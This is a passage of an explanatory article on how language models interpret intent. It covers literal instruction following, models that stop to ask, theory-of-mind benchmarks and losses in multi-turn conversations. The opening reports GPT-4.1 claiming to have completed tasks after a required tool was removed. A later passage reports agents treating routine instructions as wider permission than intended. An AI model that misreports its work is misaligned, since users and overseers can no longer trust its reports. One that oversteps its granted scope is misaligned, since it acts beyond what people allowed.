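Kirmayr and colleagues suspect that training is partly the cause. If human raters reward a reply that looks complete and don't notice what the model skipped, the model learns to finish the task. They didn't test this, but it fits a related result from the same benchmark. When they removed a tool that a task required, GPT-4.1 often claimed to have completed the task.

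The scoring is stricter than most drivers would be, because a needless question counts as a failure just as a wrong route does. In terms of the rule above, that sets c equal to L, which is hard to defend outside a test. The researchers' reason is that every question distracts the driver. The model that played the driver also made mistakes. When the researchers ran GPT-5 five times on each of the 50 tasks, those mistakes alone kept it from a perfect record on four of them. All the models in the study date from January 2026 or earlier.

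One remedy is to take the decision away from the model. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations (2026)* describes an entry for a competition based on CAR-bench, in which a model proposes each action and ordinary code makes the final decision. The code can't invent a stored preference or skip the search for one. This suits a car, where engineers know every tool and can write the checks in advance, but nobody has written a check for a question like whether Rosa wants to have lunch with Sam.

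Getting models to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem either, because they have to ask the right ones. *Do You Even Know What I Want? (2026)* reports how many questions three open models asked when their plans didn't match a person's goal. Mistral's model asked six on average, Qwen's four and Google's Gemma two. Most of the questions were about how the plan fitted the goal, and fewer than 20% of Qwen's were purely about what the goal was. Questions about fit can be useful, but only if the model already has the goal right.

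### Literal by design

Some literal behaviour comes from choices developers made in training. Anthropic said in *Claude 4 best practices* that it had trained the Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones, so customers who liked Claude going "above and beyond" might now have to request it. The company has described several later models similarly. *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* warned that Opus 4.7 was likely to take instructions more literally than Opus 4.6, so an old instruction such as "be brief" might have more effect.

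Anthropic writes in *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* that this next version "does not infer requests you didn't make" and doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next on its own. If a user asks it to reformat the first section, it leaves the other sections as they are. This tendency is strongest at lower effort settings. OpenAI similarly writes in *Using GPT-5.5* that its model interprets prompts in "a literal and thorough manner".

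The main reason for literal reading is predictability. A business that runs thousands of invoices through a model wants each one treated the same way, so a model that departs from its instructions causes problems. Anthropic says literal reading is more precise and works better for customers who have worked out their prompts carefully. OpenAI likewise presents it as a way for customers to give specific, detailed instructions when their product needs them.

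But a model that follows instructions precisely can seem less capable. Anthropic gives the example of programmers who ask Claude to review code and report only serious problems. Opus 4.8 may search as thoroughly as an earlier model and find the same bugs, but report fewer of them because it interprets "serious" more literally. The programmers see fewer bugs and may conclude that the new model is worse at finding them. Anthropic advises having the model report everything and filtering the list afterwards.

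People who write short, loose prompts have more reason to complain. According to the trade site i-SCOOP's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.7 vs ChatGPT 5.5*, Opus 4.6 would respond to "improve this proposal" with a proper rewrite, while Opus 4.7 treats the same words "as a contract", changes a few phrases and stops. This is one site's impression, and since "improve" is vague, another user might have complained about the rewrite.

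i-SCOOP also thinks that GPT-5.5 went the other way and became more autonomous, which seems to contradict OpenAI. Both can be right. OpenAI recommends telling GPT-5.5 what result to achieve and letting it choose the steps, so the model can be free about the means and still take the stated goal literally.

This kind of literalness differs from the car wash mistake, though the two can be hard to tell apart from a model's output alone. A model that reformats only the first section may well have noticed that the others look different, and left them alone because it has learned not to go beyond its instructions. A model that tells someone to walk to the car wash has missed something the instructions depend on.

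The prompts that developers recommend are further evidence that some of this behavior depends on settings. Anthropic's current *Prompting best practices* offers customers two paragraphs with opposite effects. One has Claude work out the most useful action when a request is unclear and take it, while the other has Claude give only information and recommendations until the user clearly asks for changes. If a paragraph can switch a model between these behaviors, the model must be capable of both, at least some of the time. However, in these guides, companies are describing their own products, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

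Anthropic says in the same guide that a user who writes "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get suggestions when they may have wanted the changes made. This is a strange example of reading too literally, because most people who ask for suggestions probably do want suggestions, and would be annoyed to find their work already rewritten.

### Models that stop to ask

OpenAI says in *Using GPT-6* that its next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. OpenAI designed it to be a better collaborator, so it asks when the answer could materially change the result. OpenAI admits that the model may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on.

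Much of the guide is about how to prevent this. One suggested prompt tells the model to treat phrases like "can you..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work, and not to stop after saying that it can. It is a little odd that one of the most capable models in the world might need this reminder, since people make that inference without thinking when someone asks whether they can close a door. But the prompt doesn't show how often the model gets it wrong, because developers write such lines for rare failures as well as common ones.

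OpenAI describes a similar habit in *Using GPT-6.2*. When the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. The suggested prompt has it stop only when the scope of the task changes significantly, it is stuck, the user has to make a decision, or it is about to do something destructive or irreversible. For smaller uncertainties, it should make an assumption that is easy to undo, tell the user about it and continue. The prompt roughly follows the rule for when to ask, since the model stops when q × L is large and continues when it is small.

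OpenAI also describes a way to lower c. Developers can give GPT-6.2 a tool that sends the user a question while the model continues any work that doesn't depend on the answer. Rosa's assistant could ask her about another date and book her taxi while it waits for her reply.

Anthropic's newer models are hard to rank by how literally or freely they follow instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that the model occasionally does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code, but that late in a long session it may also ask for permission when it already has what it needs. Making the model take more or less initiative overall would fix one of these problems but worsen the other.

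It is harder to say whether the newest Claude models still read literally. Anthropic's overview of its guides for each model lists literal instruction following for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. For Fable 5.2 it mentions approvals and "caution that builds up", and for Sonnet 5.5 initiative and scope. Anthropic may have moved away from literal reading, but each entry covers what changed from the previous model, so a habit that Sonnet 5.5 inherited from Sonnet 5 wouldn't appear.

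Both companies have also written down general principles. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic wants the model to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. In its Model Spec, OpenAI wants its models to respect both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. OpenAI gives more detail on when to ask, and generally wants the model to make a reasonable assumption, state it and give a helpful answer, unless the request is really unclear. Hardly anyone would object to these principles, but they are difficult to apply, because the narrow reading by Opus 4.8 that suits the business with the invoices would frustrate someone who wanted a better proposal.

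In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had meant to give. For Fable 5, Anthropic advises stating the limits of a task in advance. It suggests, for instance, telling the model to report what it finds when a user describes a problem or thinks out loud, and not to fix anything until the user asks.

Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a request, because Fable 5 tends to do better when it doesn't have to infer the intention. Rosa could have written, "Tell Sam I can't make Thursday, I'm at my sister's, but I do want to see him before he moves." The extra detail would have taken her about ten seconds and given the assistant a reason to suggest another day.

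## Theory of mind: tracking what other people believe

What Rosa's assistant should write to Sam also depends on what Sam knows. If she has changed the restaurant and nobody has told him, "See you at one!" will send him to the wrong place. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe, know and want. The term dates from 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability.

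People often need theory of mind to read an intention. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, use a story in which Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The remark is an insult if Lisa knows that Jill has just bought them, but a blunder if she thinks they came with the house. Her words are the same either way, so a listener has to work out what she believed to know what she meant.

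### Where will Sally look?

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which psychologists developed for children in the 1980s. In one version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

The facts point to the box, but Sally will look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move the marble. Small changes to the story change the answer:

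| What happens | Where the marble is | Where Sally will look |
|---|---|---|
| Anne moves the marble while Sally is away | box | basket |
| Sally watches Anne move it | box | box |
| Anne moves it while Sally is away, but the box is see-through and Sally looks around when she returns | box | box |

Only the first row contains a false belief. Someone who ignores Sally and just reports where the marble is would get only that row wrong. But someone who always said "basket" would pass it and fail the other two, so a good test needs stories both with and without a false belief.

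### Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate"

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 assigned 99% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag, and 100% to "popcorn" as what she sees when she opens it. Kosinski argued that people must either accept that such models have theory of mind or rethink the tests.

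Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the story and asked GPT-3.5 again what Sam believes:

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

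After any of these changes, Sam no longer has a good reason to expect chocolate. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" 58% of the time and "chocolate" 36% of the time. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result, which Ullman traced to an accidental double space in the prompt.

He argued that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine gets 100 simple products right, such as 5 × 5, but gets 213 × 261 completely wrong. Its average is over 99%, but it has probably memorised the answers rather than learned to multiply.

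Kosinski published a fuller study in 2024. Keller and Eisenmann explain that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for it, so that models couldn't repeat answers from their training data. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4, one of the 11 models tested, solved 75% of the tasks, about as well as a six-year-old. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) quotes Kosinski's response to the alterations, which was that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight scenarios that an older model failed.

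Eight scenarios are too few to show how common such failures are. But Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested the transparent-container scenario more systematically, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both right only 18.8% of the time. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that Kosinski's control stories ruled out some simple tricks, but want researchers to rule out others, such as learned associations, as animal researchers do.

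### What a wrong answer shows

People also fail on some altered false-belief stories. Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on several tests of theory of mind. Both the models and the people got almost everything right on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. The GPT models did poorly on altered stories, but 757 people also failed half of the alterations. We wouldn't conclude from this that those people lack theory of mind, just as we wouldn't conclude that someone can't multiply because they got 213 × 261 wrong in their head.

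Strachan and colleagues also point out that the alterations change the physical situation as well as what the character believes. A model might understand beliefs but miss what "transparent" implies. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested this by adding a few words at a time to stories about a transparent container with a wrong label. GPT-4 had to choose between the contents and the label, so guessing would score 50%.

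| Addition to the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that the errors come from limited knowledge of the world, since a model that learned from text has never seen a transparent bag. The results only partly support this explanation. Stating that anyone could see inside made no difference. Stating that the woman recognised the contents, which is a fact about her mind, helped most. Knowing that people learn about things by looking is part of theory of mind, and GPT-4 failed to apply it here.

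Other wrong answers came from caution. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, and it scored well below people on such stories. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. Llama 2 had beaten people on the original question, but the correct answer was always "no", and further tests suggested that Llama 2 simply tended to assume that characters didn't know things.

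### Reasoning models and false beliefs that aren't there

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) that reasoning models handle most of the alterations better. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude on new stories modeled on Ullman's, because his might have been in the newer models' training data. On ten questions about five of the alterations, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning and 7 without. The other three models scored between 8.5 and 9.

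In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label for it and then reads "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude incorrectly answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, much as another Claude model did with the car wash question. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models more reliably find answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of social ability.

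Nearly every model failed on two other alterations. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see the flower there, but all the models answered that he would look on the chest. In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got any credit, with half marks. The researchers suspect that these stories are hard to answer without picturing the room.

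But the flower on the suitcase is a weak test. In Ullman's version of the story, the character looks around the room when he returns. The new version leaves that out and still says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a person might reasonably answer that Adu would go to the chest first.

Claude's reasoning about this story called it "a classic false belief task", which suggests another explanation. The model may recognise the kind of story and give the usual answer. De Haan and colleagues also report scores from a benchmark of reworded Sally-Anne stories that fit this:

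| | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The last two models almost never missed a false belief but usually got the answer wrong when the character wasn't mistaken. The models that treated a lamp like a couch made a similar mistake. A test with only false beliefs would have ranked the last two far above GPT-4o, although their average scores were just 68% and 64%, compared with GPT-4o's 59.5%. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may not make this mistake.

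### Predicting a belief and adapting to it

Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what others think or do, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to those predictions. In 2024 they criticised common benchmarks for testing only the literal kind, as questions about Sally do. An assistant can, for example, correctly answer that Sam hasn't heard about the new restaurant and still leave the address out of its message.

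In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) used the same material for an acting test and a question test. In the acting test, a model has to give characters certain beliefs by moving people and objects around a building. For instance, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. In the question test, the model reads a story in which these events happen and answers questions about who believes what.

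The researchers used 600 tasks, of which 440 involved a false belief. Forty people did the acting version, with one attempt at each task. These are the results for the tasks with false beliefs:

| | Answered every question correctly | Produced the right beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
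| People | not tested | 54.8% |

The four models rank in opposite orders in the two columns, although the two Claude models differ by only one task on the questions. Two older, smaller Claude models almost never succeeded at acting. GPT-5's answers to the questions only weakly predicted whether it could act. It completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it got wrong.

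This supports Riemer's criticism, but the gap isn't purely about theory of mind. Acting requires a plan of several steps that meets all the goals at once, so a model could correctly predict what Olivia would believe and still plan badly. The characters are also simpler than people, since they go wherever the model sends them and notice everything in the room. GPT-5's lead over people should also be read with some caution, because people used a drag-and-drop screen and the models used text. People's success varied less between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

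In another test, two copies of a model have to choose the same word from a list without communicating. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Suppose one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If they know each other's jobs, both should choose "stitches", which suits a tailor and a surgeon.
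- If only the tailor knows the other's job, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has nothing but her own job to go on, and the tailor can work that out.
- If neither knows the other's job, both should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

Both players always know which of these situations they are in. Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. In the third, it had trouble unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most other models matched on the expected word in only about 20 to 30% of games in the second situation. Two players choosing at random would match on it in about 6% of games, so these models weren't guessing.

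In the second situation, the most common mistake was that the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew who he was. In many other failed games, the model tracked what both players knew in its written reasoning, but the two copies still chose different words. Riemer described this gap between predicting and adapting.

The study is weak evidence of how other leading models would do, since 12 of the 14 models tested were open models with at most 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it guess the expected words. No people played the game, so its difficulty for humans is unknown. The third situation is especially doubtful because the word list contains a clue. A clever tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" might guess that the other player is a surgeon, and the surgeon might likewise guess that the other is a tailor. They would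 then both choose "stitches", which the researchers didn't count as the expected answer.

In repeated games, players can also learn from what their opponent does. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. A program played the employer, who chooses whether to inspect, and adjusted to what the employee seemed to expect. People earned about 27 points a round and GPT-5 earned 26.6, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned between 14.2 and 18.5. In a separate game based on rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to both more and less sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

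The three weaker models improved to between 22.4 and 27.8 points when the researchers had them predict the employer's move first. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the moves better than chance, so the higher scores don't prove that thinking about the opponent helps. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned more, so a test of how models act can reward one that has misjudged its opponent. Some of the improvement may have come from being less predictable, since groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more.

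### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Scores alone can't show how a model reaches its answers. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, therefore looked inside two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, as they solved three kinds of problem:

- Belief: Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
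- Photograph: a photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- Code: a program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

Each case includes an outdated representation of the world, but only the first case involves a mind. The researchers also wrote matching problems in which nothing was out of date, for instance because Alice saw Bob move the truck.

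They concentrated on attention heads, small parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They copied one head's output from a story where Alice misses the move into a story where she sees it, and did the same in the other direction. Then they measured how far this pushed the model towards the other answer:

s = (a* − o*) − (a − o)

Here a is the model's internal score for the alternative answer, and o is its score for the original answer. The stars mark the scores after the change. If a head's output makes no difference, s is zero.

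Two groups of heads mattered most in Qwen, which has 48 layers. One group, mainly in layers 29 to 35, tracked whether a belief had diverged from the current state of the world. A later group, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When the researchers changed both the divergence and the answer, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (a correlation of 0.98).

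The heads that tracked divergence had similar effects in all three kinds of problem. The correlation between their effects was 0.87 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. Adding the signal for "out of date" from the photograph problems to the belief stories shifted the model's answers by 23.2 points on its internal scale, slightly more than the 20.9 points from the belief stories' own signal. The signal from code shifted them by 15.6. Signals transferred less well to the photograph and code problems. On code, for example, the signal from beliefs had only 36% of the effect of code's own signal.

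This is good evidence that these models don't just remember Sally-Anne stories, since such memories would not help with a list in a program. It is less clear whether this is also evidence against the models having theory of mind. De Haan and colleagues describe a common standard under which a test of theory of mind is valid only if no simpler process is enough to pass it. A photograph has no beliefs, so a process that works equally well on photographs may seem too simple to count. People may also handle beliefs and photographs differently. Sahin and colleagues cite studies in which a region on the right side of the brain responded more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though other studies cast doubt on how specialised the region is.

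But a false belief can be out of date in the same way as an old photograph, and any system that tracks beliefs has to detect this somehow. A shopkeeper who uses the same arithmetic for coins and potatoes can still count money. Likewise, if theory of mind means being able to work out what others believe, a general mechanism can be part of how a model does it.

The study makes the Sally-Anne task a weaker test of theory of mind in general. A mechanism for spotting outdated information is enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble, but not to explain why she wants it or predict what she will do if it's gone. Sahin and colleagues didn't test intentions, beliefs about other people's beliefs, or beliefs that change several times, and they don't rule out that the models have other parts specifically for beliefs.

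They also didn't examine the divergence signal when the bag is transparent. If the signal responds mainly to familiar cues, such as someone leaving the room, it could produce both the right answer about Sally and the wrong one about a character who can see what has changed.

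## Keeping track of context

To recognise that Sally's belief is out of date, a model has to know where the marble is now. Researchers call this context tracking: keeping straight what people have said, done and changed over a text or conversation. It takes at least four abilities, and a model may have some of them without the others. Suppose Priya is using a chatbot to plan a surprise party for her father. It could fail her in any of these ways:

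- Finding a fact in a long text: she pastes in the venue's 60-page contract and asks if she can bring her own cake. The model says yes, although a clause on page 41 forbids it.
- Updating what is true: she says that 40 people are coming, and later that six have dropped out. The model plans a menu for 40.
- Holding to earlier instructions: her first message said that nothing should go to her father. Two hours later, the model drafts him an invitation.
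- Sharing an understanding with a partner: she and the model have narrowed five menus down to two, and she asks for "the second one". The model gives her the second of the original five.

In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran use a benchmark that tests whether a model keeps to instructions, uses details from earlier in the conversation, avoids contradicting itself and reliably edits successive versions of a text. They revised about 54 of its tasks, partly to make them less ambiguous, since a phrase like "the second one" can be unclear to people too.

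### How a model looks back

A model's context window is the text it can take in at once, including its own earlier replies. It looks back at that text through attention heads, the same parts of the network that turned out to track outdated beliefs in the food truck stories. A head compares the current token with each earlier one and gives each a score, s, for how relevant it is. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

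wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head brings forward a mixture of information from the earlier tokens in those proportions.

Because the weights add up to 1, a long input can leave little weight for the tokens that matter. Suppose the one token that matters scores 5 and all the others score 0. It gets about 60% of the weight among 100 other tokens but only 1.5% among 10,000, although its own score hasn't changed.

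A model can make up for this by scoring the right token higher. In this example, a score of 9.6 would bring it back to about 60%. That should be fairly easy if the word "cake" appears once in Priya's contract, but harder if the clause only mentions "outside catering", or if a dozen other clauses are about cake.

### Finding a fact in a long text

In the 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models sets of 10 to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came first or last, a pattern that became known by the paper's title. GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse with the answer in the middle of 20 documents than with no documents.

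In another popular kind of test, models had to answer a question about an odd sentence hidden in a long text, and the question used nearly the same words as the sentence. A model can pass by matching words, so Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed the overlap in a 2025 test called NoLiMa. In one example, a character in the text lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while searching. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens.

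This is why the advertised length of a context window can be misleading. It is the amount of text a model accepts, but how much the model can use depends on the question. Modarressi and colleagues counted a length as usable if a model kept at least 85% of its score on short texts. By that standard, GPT-4o could use about 8,000 tokens of its 128,000-token window. That model dates from 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models. Still, a larger window doesn't guarantee that a model will find the clause about catering.

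### Where is the key?

Updating can be hard even in a very short text. Suppose there is a key in box 1, a ring in box 2 and a coin in box 3, and somebody swaps the contents of two boxes four times:

| Move | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | key | ring | coin |
| Swap 1 and 2 | ring | key | coin |
| Swap 2 and 3 | ring | coin | key |
| Swap 1 and 3 | key | coin | ring |
| Swap 1 and 2 | coin | key | ring |

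The key ends up in box 2. None of the moves mentions the key, so a model can't just look for the latest sentence about it.

If the model writes out the table, each row is easy, because it needs only the row above and one move. If it has to answer immediately, it must work everything out in a single pass through its layers, and each layer can build only on the ones below. It may not need a layer for every move, because it can combine moves. The first two swaps together send whatever is in box 1 to box 3, and the last two send whatever is in box 3 to box 2. Combining moves in pairs takes two rounds for four moves, three rounds for eight and about ten for a thousand.

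But the number of rounds grows with the number of moves, while the number of layers is fixed. Theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal implies that, at least with five or more boxes, a network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't get the answer right for lists of moves of every length, unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false. Writing out the steps removes this limit, because the model makes a new pass through all its layers for each token it writes.

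The theory explains why writing things down helps so much with this kind of problem. But the model will rely on what it wrote, so a mistake in the second row will probably spread to all the rows after it. The theory doesn't give the number of moves at which a particular model will fail, let alone explain a menu for 40 after a single cancellation.

### Jay's snowballs

People often give a chatbot their request in pieces, and it may have to change its answer after each new piece. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting complete requests into parts. One example is a school arithmetic problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

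The split version has five parts. The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that some melt. A model that answers after the fourth part will naturally give three hours, and then has to change that answer after the fifth.

The researchers did this with 90 to 120 requests for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and revealed at most one part per message. They tested 15 models, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each request ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

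Models scored 39% lower on average when a request was split across several messages than when they got it all at once. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models kept about 95% of their performance when they received the same parts as a list in one message, so the wording of the parts didn't cause the drop. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the rest.

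Laban and colleagues divided the loss into a decline in ability and a decline in reliability. They measured ability by a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of a request, and unreliability by the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. They concluded that models can mostly still do the tasks but become much less reliable.

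This conclusion depends partly on the measure. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. On these tasks, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten gets the same ability score as one that always succeeds, because its 90th-percentile score is still a success. A large drop in the success rate will therefore show up almost entirely as unreliability. Still, the finding means that a second attempt is often worthwhile, since a model that got lost in one conversation may well succeed in another.

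The simulated conversations also differ from real ones. People rarely give out one detail at a time, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the researchers split complicated requests into only two parts. The researchers think their results probably understate the problem, because every simulated user eventually supplied everything the model needed. But the simulated users seldom objected to wrong answers. Many real users would, and in the large sample of conversations with Claude, pointing out a mistake often led to a productive outcome.

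### How newer models do

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models got 91.7% right when everything was in one message and 55.4% right when it was spread over several.

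They also tested whether accuracy changes when a user considers changing a detail. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, which costs $300. Partway through, the user suggests that it was two bags, then either accepts the change, which makes the answer $150, or rejects it. Accepted changes lowered accuracy by another 5.6 points and rejected ones by 8.1. Some of this drop comes from the longer conversation, since two harmless questions about the same detail lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

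In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 a task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna used it anyway and answered $8. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake when a user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of a pay cheque and it kept using 20%. About 60% of the errors that appeared only after a rejected change contained the rejected detail.

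The overall drop is harder to interpret. In the multi-turn tests, Chen and colleagues limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning, which is little room for a reasoning model. The limit was even lower for single messages, so it can't explain the whole gap. Five of the eight models also scored either 42% or 43% on the split database tasks despite differing a lot in size, so something in the test itself may be limiting their scores.

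Laban's own follow-up found a much smaller loss from gradual revealing. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, used maths problems from the same collection as the one about Jay. These are GPT-5.5's scores:

| What the user did during the conversation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gave the whole problem at once | 99.0% |
| Added details twice | 96.0% |
| Corrected details twice | 97.0% |
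| Switched to a related task twice | 87.5% |
| All of these, six changes in total | 80.5% |

In Chen and colleagues' test, by contrast, splitting up maths problems lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 95% to 77% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 95% to 65%. Tack and colleagues used only three turns for the version with added details and left the models' reasoning at its default setting, and either difference could have affected the results. I would be cautious about any single figure for how much performance current models lose.

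Models seem to have more trouble when a user switches tasks. For instance, a user might ask for a list of bank customers who meet certain conditions and then want only the number of them. The model has to drop the old task but keep the conditions. When Tack and colleagues had GPT-5.1 state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two added details, but 82% after two switches. Its score on software tasks also fell from 72% to 0% with all six changes, but that is weaker evidence of confusion, because it tended to use up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn.

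Other recent tests found smaller losses. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), ten models scored 17% lower on factual questions when the questions were split over several turns, and letting the models look up documents didn't remove the loss. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The follow-up scores may be too low, because the model that marked the answers couldn't see the results of earlier tool calls.

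Anthropic describes the problem more mildly in its guide to Opus 4.8, writing that vague prompts filled in over several turns tend to make the model use tokens less efficiently and sometimes make it perform worse. It recommends giving the task, intent and constraints in the first message.

### The trouble with an early guess

Laban and colleagues think models get lost mainly because they answer too soon and then build on that answer. In the Python and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. Answers also tended to get longer as the conversation went on. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written in response to a complete request, as if the models had patched old attempts instead of starting again.

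The comparison of early and late answers doesn't prove that answering early does the harm, because models may have waited longer with some problems than with others. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a better test. The researchers took finished conversations, changed what the model could see and had it regenerate only the last reply. For Python tasks, a second model worked out the request from the user's messages alone, and the researchers replaced the conversation with that description and any earlier work the second model considered correct. GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 15.8% to 64.4%. Because the user had supplied the same information both times, this is good evidence that the model's own replies were part of the problem. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary conversations, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult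 cases.

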